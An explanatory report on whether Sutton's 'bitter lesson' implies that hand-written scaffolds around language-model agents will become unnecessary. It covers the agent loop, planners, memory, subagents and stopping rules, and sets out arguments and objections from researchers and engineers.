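# The bitter lesson applied to language-model agents

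## What Sutton's essay says and what an agent is made of

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the long run in the history of artificial intelligence, methods that can use ever more computation beat methods built on what people know about the problem. Rich Sutton named it in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, with examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it toward the behaviour that scores well. Many people who build agents out of language models think the same history is repeating in their work, because they write elaborate code around a model and a year later a newer model seems to do as well without it.

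### The essay

Sutton's reason is economic. The cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, a generalisation of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers start a project with a fixed amount of computing, so almost the only way they can do better is to add knowledge of the domain. But "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project", as Sutton puts it, much more computation becomes available. Systems that depend on their designers' knowledge gain little from it, while general methods keep improving as computation grows. He names two general methods that seem to do so with no visible limit: search, which tries a great many possibilities and keeps the best, and learning, which adjusts a system from data or from its own experience.

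The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Some twenty years later, Go programs also succeeded with search, combined with estimates of how good each position is, which they learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, statistical methods that did far more computation beat entries built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later relied even more on computation and even less on human knowledge. Vision researchers once programmed their systems to look for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features, but neural networks that learn what to look for have replaced those methods.

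From these cases Sutton draws a pattern in four steps:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which scales up search and learning.

In the third step, Sutton makes a stronger claim, that hand-built knowledge does harm as well as becoming unnecessary. One reason is that researchers who put time and commitment into one approach have less for the other. The second is that knowledge-based methods tend to grow complicated in ways that make extra computation harder to use. In an agent, this second problem would look like a fixed sequence of steps that once kept a weak model on track and now stops a strong one from taking a better route.

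The essay is weaker support for predictions than its reputation suggests. Sutton argues from four histories that he picked himself and gives no rates or dates, so readers can't use the essay to predict how long a given piece of engineering will last. He also leaves room for some design by hand. He notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, a hand-designed operation in which the same small filter passes over every part of an image. He advises building in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", and engineers still have to build those. He did not have language-model agents in mind in 2019, and he has since questioned whether language models are an example of his lesson.

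### One failing test, step by step

In this report, an agent is a language model that acts in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again until the task is done. The scaffold is everything engineers write around the model to make this possible. Many papers of 2026 use "harness" instead, and *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, treats the two words as near-synonyms.

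*How the agent loop works*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called `auth.ts`.

The scaffold first puts together a prompt, which is all the text the model will read and is much longer than the user's request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the prompt for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. That prompt includes instructions that OpenAI wrote for the particular model, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, the user's standing instructions, the folder and command line in use, and, at the end, the user's request.

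The model then outputs a request to run `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The model cannot run the command itself, so its request is structured text that names a tool and what to do with it. The scaffold reads that text, runs the command, adds the output (three failures) to the end of the conversation and calls the model again. On the second turn, the model outputs a request to read `auth.ts` and the test file. On the third, it outputs requests to edit the code and rerun the tests, and all three now pass. On the fourth, it tells the user that it has fixed the bug. The scaffold ends the job because this message contains no tool request.

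That is a complete agent, with a model, a prompt, tools, a loop and a stopping rule. One example is mini-SWE-agent, built at Princeton and Stanford as a research baseline. The program keeps a list of messages that starts with the instructions and the task. On each pass through the loop, it checks the limits on steps and cost, sends the whole list to the model, adds the reply, runs any commands the reply contains and adds their output. Barbaste and colleagues put the core of it at roughly 100 lines. Its only tool is a command line, which is enough because an agent can read, search and edit files with typed commands. A scaffold with little more than a loop and a command line is called a minimal scaffold. SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real problem reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, has a leaderboard that runs every model in mini-SWE-agent so that differences in score come from the models.

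Deciding when to stop is harder than the example suggests, since a model can get stuck repeating itself or declare success too early. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of turns or the money spent, but sets neither cap by default. A cap of two tool-using turns would have ended the `auth.ts` job before the edit. Among the agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Google's Gemini CLI stops after 100 turns unless the user changes the setting, and also when the model makes the same tool call five times. The agent Pi deliberately has no cap. In Hermes, from the company Nous Research, if the model has changed code and offers a final answer without fresh evidence that the code works, the scaffold rejects the answer and makes the model continue. The model in Anthropic's example reran the tests without any such rule. The habit of checking code before finishing can therefore come from a programmer's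 rule or from the model's own behaviour, and a good part of the dispute over scaffolds is about habits of this kind.

Longer jobs need parts that the `auth.ts` example doesn't, the first of which is memory. The model works only from the text the scaffold sends in each call, so the scaffold sends the entire conversation every time. If every step adds about the same amount of text, the total sent over a job grows with the square of the number of steps, as Bolin concedes, though reusing earlier computation avoids most of the repeated work. There is also a hard limit on how much text a model can read at once. Most large scaffolds handle this with context compression, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary when it gets too long. Anthropic warns developers that instructions from early in a conversation may be lost this way, and advises them to put lasting rules in a file called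 `CLAUDE.md`, which the scaffold inserts again with every request. mini-SWE-agent doesn't compress the history and lets it grow.

A planner is the part of a scaffold that breaks a task into steps before or while the model works. In its mild form, it is a tool the model can use. Codex has one called `update_plan`, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a to-do list that the model can write and tick off. In a stronger form, the programmer's code makes the model write a plan first and then takes it through the steps, whether or not the model would have worked that way. Anthropic now switches on the to-do tools by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models, because it says newer ones keep track of multi-step work without a written list. This is a company's account of its own product, and a default setting is not a controlled test, but it is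 a clear example of the change that believers in the bitter lesson expect.

The main agent can also hand part of a task to a subagent, which is a separate model run. If the login code had been spread over hundreds of files, the main agent might have sent a subagent to find every place that uses it. A subagent in Claude Code starts with a fresh conversation and returns only its final answer, so the main agent's history includes a short report but not the pages of searching behind it.

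### What engineers write and what training supplies

The model is the learned part. Its makers train it on a vast body of text and then, increasingly, with RL on tasks like the one above. The scaffold is mostly hand-written. In practice, nearly every component is partly learned and partly hand-written.

| Part | Written by hand | Learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | The code that runs each action and returns the result | The choice of the next action |
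| Prompt | The instructions and tool descriptions | The ability to follow them |
| Tools | The programs themselves | Which tool to use, and with what input |
| Planner | A to-do tool, or a fixed plan-first sequence | The content of the plan |
| Memory | When to compress, and which files to insert again | The summary |
| Subagents | The means of starting one and passing back its answer | When to delegate, and what to ask for |
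| Stopping rule | Caps on turns and money, checks on the final answer | The judgement that the work is finished |

Systems differ widely in how much they leave to the model and how much to the scaffold. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that they give the model between 0 and 37 tools to call. In seven of the 13, the main structure is the plain loop of the `auth.ts` example, where the model picks each step. Agentless is at the other extreme, since its programmers fixed the order in advance so that it finds the faulty code, repairs it and then checks the repair. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) compares Codex CLI, the open-source agent OpenCode and a small research prototype, and finds that all three use the same simple loop with the model in charge. The large products have therefore already given up some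 control that a scaffold could have kept, even while adding a lot of other code.

The eleven agents in Barbaste and colleagues' study range from about 5,000 lines of code to about 1.1 million, the largest being Codex. Most of the code in the large ones has little to do with solving the task. It handles safety, the user interface, extensions and the connections between programs. Sutton's argument concerns performance, so it doesn't obviously apply to a permission check or a nicer screen. The size of a million-line product therefore can't show that scaffolding matters, or that it is bloat, without an account of what the lines do.

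Hand-written code can also implement a general method. Moatless Tools, the agent with 37 actions in Rombaut's sample, explores many candidate repairs with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that spends more effort on the branches that look promising and is familiar from programs that play Go. People wrote the search code, but it can use as much computation as it is given. The 37 hand-designed actions look much more like the built-in knowledge that Sutton warns about, while a while loop contains almost no knowledge of programming.

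The border between the two columns also moves. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe how developers increasingly train planning, tool use, verification and error recovery into the model itself by having it practise in simulated working environments. Researchers call this internalising, because the model learns to do unaided what a scaffold used to do for it. Guo and colleagues do not expect the scaffold to vanish, but they expect a continuing question of how much behaviour to train and how much to leave in code. They also describe systems that adjust the scaffold automatically, which would make it less hand-written.

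### The question in a form that evidence can answer

As models improve, does the hand-written part stop helping, start to hurt, or move elsewhere?

The first two possibilities concern the difference between two scores. For one model and one set of tasks, let E be the share of tasks the model solves in an elaborate scaffold and M the share it solves in a minimal one. E − M measures how much the extra code helps that model. A single difference is little evidence about the bitter lesson, which concerns change over time. The useful experiment therefore repeats the comparison for a series of models from weak to strong. *Beyond the Model* (2026) uses this design, with mini-SWE-agent as the minimal scaffold, OpenCode as the elaborate one, and ten openly available models ranked by coding ability, five from the Qwen family and five from DeepSeek.

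If E − M shrinks toward zero as the models get stronger, the scaffold has stopped helping them solve more tasks, provided the tasks are still hard for the strongest model in the series. On easy tasks, a strong model solves nearly everything in any scaffold, so the difference disappears. If E − M falls below zero, the scaffold has started to hurt. This may have happened in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), where five of twelve comparisons between a richer scaffold and mini-SWE-agent were clearly negative and none were clearly positive. A scaffold that solves no extra tasks may still be useful if it solves the same ones with far less computation.

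The subtraction does not reveal the third possibility. Suppose a new model does as well in a minimal scaffold as its predecessor did in an elaborate one. General learning may have made the old code unnecessary, as in Sutton's pattern. Or engineers at the company that trained the model may have spent a year writing practice tasks, simulated workplaces and scoring rules that taught it the habits the scaffold used to enforce. E − M is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at how much people still write by hand and where they write it.

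## The argument for agents and the people who make it

Most engineers who expect the gain from elaborate scaffolds to disappear rely on the same argument, though they rarely set it out in full. Pieced together from their talks and posts, it goes like this:

1. Each part of a scaffold encodes a guess about something the model cannot do reliably by itself.
2. Models improve quickly and in a predictable direction.
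3. Once a guess has become false, the part built on it constrains the model.
4. So the gain from any given scaffold shrinks as models improve, and it may turn negative.

The argument starts from the premise that, as Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic puts it, every component of a scaffold "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long jobs too early as the conversation neared the limit on what the model can read, so Anthropic's engineers wrote code that cleared the conversation and started a fresh run with notes from the old one. When they used the same scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer stopped early, and they called the resets "dead weight".

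Some parts of a scaffold encode a guess about the model's weaknesses and others don't, and which ones do is an empirical question. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists several parts that exist for other reasons, such as permission checks, interface code and the order of the prompt. The order matters because text that Anthropic's servers have recently processed costs a tenth of the normal price, so a good scaffold puts the unchanging instructions first. A smarter model doesn't prove any of these parts wrong, because they aren't guesses about what it can do. Models can still take over some of this work, though. In one mode of Claude Code, a second copy of Claude judges whether a command is safe, which reduces the need for specially written tools.

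The claim that models improve quickly is also empirical, and it is generally well supported. But a scaffold makes up for a particular weakness, and not every weakness goes away at the same speed. Atharva Raykar of the software company nilenso makes this point in *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age*. He expects steady gains in coding, search and mathematics, where a training process can check the result. He thinks the amount of text a model can read at once has grown less reliably, so he advises developers to keep subagents and context compression.

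The claim about constraint has the least evidence. The resets took time and money, but Anthropic reports no test in which they made Opus 4.5 do worse. A stale part could plausibly still do harm. Raykar describes early coding assistants that split a project's code into chunks, used a separate search to select some, and pasted them into the prompt before the model started. Newer assistants tell the model how to search and let it do the searching. If the separate search picks the wrong chunks, the model starts with the wrong text, even if it could have found the right text itself. Only a comparison of the two designs with the same model can show how often this matters.

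Some parts may also become more useful as models improve, which the argument leaves out. Anthropic tested context compression on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions that agents answer by browsing the web. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compression budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic attributes this to newer models being better at choosing what to keep. The compression code contains little knowledge about web research, so in Sutton's terms it is closer to a general method than to built-in expertise.

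### Three claims of different strength

Some people draw much stronger conclusions from this argument than others do. To distinguish these conclusions, we need a third score in addition to E (in an elaborate scaffold) and M (in a minimal one). This score, E*, is the share of tasks a model solves in the best scaffold anyone has written for it.

- **Weak claim:** each scaffold expires. For any fixed scaffold, E − M falls toward zero or below as models improve.
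- **Middle claim:** scaffolds as a class matter less over time. E* − M falls too, although engineers keep writing new scaffolds for new models.
- **Strong claim:** agents will need almost no scaffold. E* − M ends up close to zero on nearly all tasks.

The four steps above lead only to the weak claim. Engineers could replace their scaffold every year with another that helps the new model just as much with whatever it still does poorly. The middle claim also requires that models improve faster than engineers find useful things to add. The strong claim further requires that the remaining gap close instead of levelling off.

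The measured benefit of scaffolds depends heavily on the choice of tasks, because any scaffold's gain disappears on tasks that have become easy, and people give better models harder tasks. Scaffolds may therefore help less and less on last year's tasks while helping as much as ever on this year's.

### Adding structure and removing it later

The advice most relevant to the weak claim comes from a talk by Hyung Won Chung, then a researcher at OpenAI. Stanford (2024) lists the talk for 11 April 2024 as a lecture on the history of the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models.

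In *Stanford CS25*, Chung began by noting that the same money buys about ten times more computation every five years. He then drew Sutton's pattern as a graph of performance against computation, in which a method with less built-in structure starts behind one with more and later overtakes it. He added a third curve for a method with even less structure, which needs far more computation before it takes off.

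Because of that third curve, Chung advises researchers to add the structure they need today and remove it when they have more computation, rather than build in as little as possible from the start. The best amount of structure depends on how much computation and data they have, and a researcher who goes straight to the least structured method will have something that doesn't work yet. He thinks researchers are good at adding structure but bad at removing it, because they can publish a paper about a clever addition and get little credit for a removal.

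Chung's examples all concern the design of the model itself. The original transformer, built for translation, had separate sets of learned parameters for the input and the output. That was reasonable for translating English into German, but it makes little sense in a chat, where the answer in one turn becomes part of the input in the next. Letting the model use later words as well as earlier ones when processing each word of the input raised scores on a 2018 question-answering test by perhaps 20 points, as Chung remembers it. In larger models he and his colleagues saw little difference, though he called this evidence highly anecdotal.

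Chung's structures limit what a model can learn during training, whereas an agent's scaffold limits what a finished model does on a particular job. Most application developers don't train models, and get a better one every few months. His curves might have the same shape for scaffolds, but he doesn't test that in the talk. He also said that whatever is better in the long run "almost necessarily looks worse now". If he is right, an elaborate scaffold's better performance today is not evidence against him, and only repeated comparisons over several generations of models could be.

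### Martin's three rules

Lance Martin carried Chung's advice over to applications. He had built a research agent that avoided tool calls because models made them unreliably in early 2024, and he admits that he was slow to revisit the decision when they improved. He drew three rules from the experience:

1. Understand the structure of the application, including the assumptions about model performance in its design.
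2. Re-evaluate that structure as models improve.
3. Make the structure easy to remove.

The last rule affects which software a developer should build on. Martin still uses an agent framework, LangGraph, but only its low-level building blocks, because he thinks high-level abstractions make it harder to remove structure later. He also passes on a bolder suggestion from Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, that it can be worthwhile to build products that don't quite work yet, since the models will improve enough to make them work. A developer who follows this suggestion skips some of the temporary scaffold and accepts a worse product in the meantime, which makes sense only if the missing ability arrives soon.

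Martin has since joined Anthropic, where he wrote *Agent Harness Design*. In it, he reduces the second rule to a question, "What can I stop doing?", that developers should keep asking about their scaffolds. Martin says the bitter lesson also strongly influenced his colleague Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code.

*Scaling Managed Agents*, which Martin wrote with Gabe Cemaj and Michael Cohen, applies the rule about easy removal to Anthropic's infrastructure. The company's hosted service has separate interfaces for the record of events, the loop that calls the model, and the environment where code runs, so engineers can replace any one without touching the others. The article compares this to an operating system, where the same command reads a file from a 1970s disk or a modern solid-state drive. Anthropic expects the interfaces to last even as the loop changes.

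In *On Engineering AI Systems that Endure The Bitter Lesson*, Omar Khattab (2025) makes a similar distinction but divides the work differently. He advises developers to separate the description of what an application must accomplish from the prompts and inference strategies that accomplish it, because a new model can disrupt the prompts and strategies at any time. People would still write the description by hand. Raykar also accepts the weak claim with reservations. He tells developers to build hand-designed workflows where the model isn't good enough yet and to make them especially easy to delete. He expects some hand-written work to last, such as retrying failed operations and designing a good interface. He also sees no need for an agent loop in a job like sorting records into categories, which doesn't require repeated actions.

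### Do scaffolds as a class matter less?

Chung comes close to the middle claim when he sums up seventy years of AI research as a move toward more general methods with weaker built-in assumptions. That trend over decades doesn't establish what will happen to agents in the next few years.

In a talk transcribed by VoiceTube, a speaker who described an agent in use at the finance company Ramp made a similar case for applications. The speaker argued that a system that can use more computation without extra effort from its developers tends to beat a rigid, fixed one. Raykar agrees where success is easy to check, and advises developers to leave the method to the agent. Both expect a smaller share of an agent's performance to come from code that prescribes the steps, though neither says that hand-written code will stop mattering.

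Rajasekaran accepts the weak claim and rejects the middle one. He had built a scaffold for writing whole applications, with a planner, an agent that wrote the code in stages, and an evaluator that tested the result. With Opus 4.6, he removed the stages but kept the planner, because without it the agent built applications with fewer features. The evaluator had become unnecessary for jobs the new model did well alone, but it still caught faults in harder ones, such as a music program in which the user couldn't drag clips along the timeline.

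He concluded that the space of interesting scaffolds "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves. He allows that in some cases the scaffold will matter less and developers can wait for the next model. His evidence is a handful of long runs, which he judged largely by using the applications himself, so it can't settle a claim about scaffolds in general. But it shows how the weak claim can be true of each part of a scaffold while the scaffold as a whole remains useful, because he used the better model to attempt something more ambitious.

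### Almost no scaffold at all

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI who works on reasoning models, made the best-known statement of the strong claim in June 2025, in the Latent Space podcast episode *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. When the hosts asked about models that play the video game Pokémon, which got much further with custom scaffolds, Brown answered that "the ideal harness is no harness" and called scaffolds a crutch that models would eventually move beyond. He had opposed building one to test OpenAI's models on the game. Without one, OpenAI's o3 did not get very far, and Brown was content for models to do terribly on the test until they improved in general.

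Brown supports the forecast with a recent example. Before there were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, developers built systems that called GPT-4o or similar models many times to produce something like reasoning. OpenAI then trained reasoning models, and according to Brown, they could reason when simply given the question, and the older systems in many ways made the results worse. He expects the scaffolds that people now build on top of reasoning models to become unnecessary too, along with routers, which send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one.

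This is a good example of a lab training into a model what developers had been doing by hand, but it is only one case, and Brown gave no figures for it on the podcast. The old systems also made up for a specific weakness, the lack of extended reasoning, so training may not as easily replace a part that manages a week of work or lets several agents share files.

Brown's position was more cautious than his slogan. He said he could be wrong about routers. He thought developers whose products benefit from such components should use them for now, but advised against spending six months on something they might have to throw away in six months. In practice that is the weak claim. One of the hosts replied that everyone gives this advice but nobody has concrete suggestions for how to follow it. Brown also had no objection to giving a model a tool that checks whether a chess move is legal, as long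 as the model chooses whether to use it, so "no harness" still allows tools.

In 2026, a year after his forecast, Brown listed in *RL for LLMs*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, how long successive systems could work on a problem: seconds for OpenAI's o1, minutes for o3, and hours for the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The last entry was "Today, scaffolds operate over days/weeks", so the longest runs on the list depend on scaffolds. This doesn't refute his forecast, which was only that models would outgrow scaffolds eventually, and he closed the slides with Sutton's words about search and learning. But a believer in the strong claim would most like to see a model do the longest-running work without a scaffold.

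Gregor Zunic, co-founder of Browser Use, which makes tools for agents that operate web browsers, makes a strong claim about today's agents in *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks* (January 2026). He writes that an agent is "just a for-loop of messages" and that all the value lies in the model trained with RL. His company's first agents had thousands of lines of abstractions, and he says they worked until his team tried to change anything.

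Three months later he decided that he hadn't gone far enough. In *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*, Zunic argues that even small helper functions for clicking, typing and scrolling are constraints that the trained model has to work around. The new version gives the model direct access to the low-level protocol that controls Chrome, along with a file of instructions and some Python helpers, and lets it write whatever else it needs. The instructions and helpers are still a small scaffold. His complaint about the first agents, that every experiment turned into a fight with the framework, is mostly that the code was hard to change, which could be true even if the code raised an agent's score.

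### Who gains if the argument is right

Several of these people work for companies that sell models. OpenAI and Anthropic benefit if developers believe that nearly all of an agent's value lies in the model, because those developers then have reason to spend their money on models and little on other companies' software. Chung was at OpenAI when he gave his talk, and The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025) relayed a report that he was leaving for Meta, which also develops models. Zunic is outside the big laboratories, but Browser Use advertises its own custom models and browser infrastructure, which would keep their value if agent frameworks lost theirs.

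The commercial interest doesn't always favor the same conclusion, though. Anthropic also sells scaffolds, including Claude Code and the hosted service in *Scaling Managed Agents*. A developer who believes that any home-made loop will soon be out of date has a reason to rent one from Anthropic. Elaborate scaffolds can also increase spending on the model. In one of Rajasekaran's comparisons, the full scaffold cost over 20 times as much as a single agent on the same request.

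People at the laboratories have an advantage as witnesses because they see new models before anyone else does. They also help decide what those models learn, so when Brown predicts that training will replace what developers now write by hand, he is partly describing work that his own employer can choose to do.

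## Objections in principle and the replies to them

Several objections to the bitter lesson don't depend on benchmark scores. If correct, they would weaken the three claims about scaffolds to different degrees. An objection can refute the strong claim, that agents will end up needing almost no scaffolds, without refuting the weak claim, that each scaffold becomes unnecessary as models improve.

### Human design inside the general methods

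About a week after Sutton published his essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the winning methods were full of human design. His main example is convolution, a hand-designed operation that Sutton himself notes vision networks have kept. It lets a network recognise an object anywhere in the picture, and Brooks thinks that making the network learn this from examples would increase the computation by many orders of magnitude.

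Brooks also describes a network trained for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red, but the network couldn't reliably work out an object's true colour from the colours in a camera image. Developers could fix this with a huge new set of labelled pictures. Brooks replies that people would then be putting their knowledge into the labels, and he calls it "sleight of hand" to say that human knowledge has left the system.

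KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) reports that the researcher Shimon Whiteson also disagreed with Sutton. Even Sutton's chess example relied partly on human knowledge. In his notes on the essay, the writer and scientist Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, evaluated about 200 million positions per second but judged them by roughly 8,000 features. Many of these features came from chess expertise, such as how much a rook is worth behind a pawn that may soon capture something. Nielsen guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that a pure learning system would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997.

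Sutton has a good reply to part of this. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, he says that AI needs "fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation. On this view, the test for a piece of human design is whether it keeps improving as computation grows. A convolutional network improves with more data and bigger machines. Deep Blue's list of features improved only when experts studied its games and wrote new features, and AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone, later played without such a list.

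One of Brooks's readers suggested in the comments the useful refinement of building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, but added that it isn't at all obvious how to do this. For agents, a loop that runs commands easily meets this standard. A rule that makes the model write a full plan before it opens any file fails to meet it whenever the best plan depends on what is in the files.

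Brooks's objection therefore has little force against the weak claim, since he never denies that particular pieces of built-in knowledge get overtaken. It has more force against the idea that a shrinking scaffold means people are doing less. He wants to count everything that goes into a solution, including all the human ingenuity, and neither E nor M does that. If the work has moved into writing practice tasks, the strong claim could come true and Brooks could still be right.

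Econlib published a similar view in February 2026, that human insight has moved from encoding intelligence directly to shaping and steering systems that learn. A reader replied that better learning algorithms don't refute Sutton, and that AI labs are trying to automate AI research, so people may do less of the steering too. The point about steering is a forecast, but it challenges the right assumption, because Brooks's objection depends on human work staying necessary wherever it moves.

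### Work without a score

In August 2025 the technology writer Drew Breunig raised a different problem in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, that learning needs a measurable goal. He was answering Ethan Mollick, who studies how organisations use AI and had described companies with the "garbage can" model from organisational theory. In this model, problems, solutions and decision-makers are thrown together, and decisions happen when they collide. Much of what such a company knows is unwritten. Mollick suggested that this might not matter, because an agent could train on outputs alone, so a company that could define good work and supply enough examples might get good results without understanding its own processes.

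Breunig doubts that most organisations can define quality or record the interactions behind their work. Chess and Go have clear winners, and speech recognition can be checked against a written transcript, but most companies he has dealt with struggle to state their objectives. When companies do set numerical targets, staff game them, and a trick that meets a sales target may lose the customer. This problem doesn't arise in chess because the rules have no holes, so a trick that wins the game is still a win. A company with a firm definition of quality would still need to record those interactions, because the learning system needs data on which actions are available.

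Silver and Sutton (2025) give the best reply in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They distinguish rewards based on a person's opinion of an action from "grounded" rewards, which measure its consequences. An expert's rating of a health assistant's advice is the first kind, and the user's resting heart rate some months later is the second. They list dozens of possible grounded rewards that the world already produces, including cost, error rates, sales, profit and exam results. No single measure would suit a general assistant, so they propose using a neural network as the reward function. For example, when a user asks for help with Spanish, the network picks exam results as the signal, and the user's later satisfaction corrects the network if it has picked badly. They concede that people game goals as well, and that this process doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

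Many of the signals an agent could learn from arrive late. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked how an AI could learn to build a startup when the payoff might take ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, a method he invented. The system learns to predict the final outcome from its present position, and it is rewarded immediately for any action that raises the prediction. When a chess program takes a piece, its predicted chance of winning goes up, so it can learn from the capture before the game ends. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, a response to the interview, Andrej Karpathy (2025) did not find this compelling for a startup and suspected that people do something other than reinforcement learning there. A chess program can also play millions of games to make its predictions accurate, while a founder may see only one company through to the end.

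Breunig's objection is strong against training a model directly on office work, but weaker as a defence of scaffolds, because the engineers who write them have the same problem. A team that can't tell good output from bad can't measure E − M either, and its scaffold may stay in use because nobody can show that it is useless. The advantage of a hand-written rule is that one employee can state it once, without thousands of examples. But a capable model can read that rule in a minimal scaffold too, so the rule may remain useful after the rest of the scaffold is removed.

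The weak claim is therefore safe in areas like coding, where tests can check the result. The middle claim, that scaffolds as a class matter less over time, depends on whether a model that learns from tasks with a score also gets better at tasks without one. Neither Breunig nor Silver and Sutton test that. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, published in April 2025, called this transfer perhaps the biggest challenge for RL, since the reasoning models of the time had improved a lot at mathematics but not necessarily at knowledge or creative work. Those models are now well over a year old, so their results are a reason to test current models but don't show that the same limit remains.

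### Facts that training cannot supply

Some information doesn't exist yet when a company trains its model. Sam Komesarook makes this point with a thought experiment in *To Scaffold or Not to Scaffold* (2026), published on the blog of a company that sells software to agent developers. Suppose a model could read any amount of text and reason well enough to solve any problem in one pass. It could check whether a figure on page 5 of a financial statement matched the one on page 800, which now takes elaborate engineering. But it still couldn't know how the other side in a negotiation would respond to an offer, or which version of a web page customers would prefer, until somebody made the offer or ran the test. If it were repairing a live system, one service could change while it was reasoning about another.

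Sutton makes a closely related argument, which he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. When Patel asked how new employees learn what they need to know about a company and its clients, Sutton said that this knowledge "can't all have been put in in advance". He gave Sequoia Capital's interviewers the example of their own thoughts, which mattered to him because they were discussing investment, but which no simulated data could supply.

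This argument rules out an agent without a loop, but hardly anyone proposes one. In the `auth.ts` example, the model couldn't have known which tests were failing until the scaffold ran them, but a minimal scaffold can run them. Brown's "no harness" still allows tools, and Zunic's stripped-down browser agent keeps its connection to Chrome. The loop and the command line count toward both E and M, so the need for them can't increase E − M.

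Komesarook's list of things that will last goes further and includes code that waits and retries, records of the agent's actions, ways to undo them, and human approval for regulated decisions. Nielsen writes that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators, and he thinks it unfair to define AI as whatever is difficult to do with old-fashioned programming and then declare that learning always wins. Much of what Komesarook wants to keep is ordinary software of that kind. So there will be code around models for a long time, and anyone who reads the strong claim as denying this is wrong. But an approval step exists to keep a person accountable, and like the permission checks in Anthropic's list, it has little bearing on the middle claim.

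Memory is a harder case. An agent that works for the same person for a year needs to keep what it learns about the job, and today's agents mostly keep it as text in files and summaries. Karpathy regards files like `CLAUDE.md` as a form of learning after training that changes text instead of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Silver and Sutton's definition of RL allows adaptation through text as well as weights. But in 2026 Sutton scorned the idea that a system whose weights never change could acquire real expertise.

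Updating an agent's weights while it works is difficult. Javed explained to Sequoia Capital that if developers update a whole model on one new example, they damage what it knew before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. He said Cursor avoids this with its code-completion model by collecting data from many users and making one update from the whole batch. That doesn't help a user who wants to teach their own copy something specific. Sutton says the problem is "totally curable" if each weight learns at its own speed and the network keeps gaining fresh, randomly initialised units. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems, so they have a stake in this being true.

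If they succeed, the code that stores notes and compresses histories could be among the next parts to become unnecessary. If they don't, that code makes up for a weakness that models of the present type may keep even as they get better at everything else. Patel thinks there may be an easier solution, in which a model learns to use fine-tuning itself as one of its tools, though he says he is agnostic about whether it would work. This is the part of the information objection that could seriously weaken the middle claim, and whether it does depends on an unsolved research problem.

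### A cheaper model with better tools

A scaffold can also be useful because it lets a team use a smaller model. In *When will language models be good enough?* (2026), Colin Raffel compares language models with airliners. Around 1965 some people expected planes to keep getting faster, but supersonic travel cost too much, and airliners today still look much like the Boeing 747. Raffel cites an estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI that the cost of training leading models grows about fivefold a year, and he asks when the improvement will stop justifying the expense.

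Raffel's example comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Fable, a powerful model from Anthropic, to fix a small fault in a user interface. The model built its own framework for running the program and taking screenshots, at great expense, before it changed two lines of CSS, the code that controls how a web page looks. Raffel believes a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. He may well be right, but nobody ran the comparison. The model also wrote the tool it was missing, which is what Zunic wants agents to do. Whether that was wasteful depends on whether anyone uses the framework again.

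Breunig offers a more developed case from chess. Leela, a program that taught itself the game at enormous scale, was a pure example of the bitter lesson. Its rival Stockfish had excellent search but was handicapped by the rules people had written for judging positions. The Stockfish team used Leela's technique to train a network hundreds of times smaller and placed it inside their search. The resulting program beat Leela and runs on a phone.

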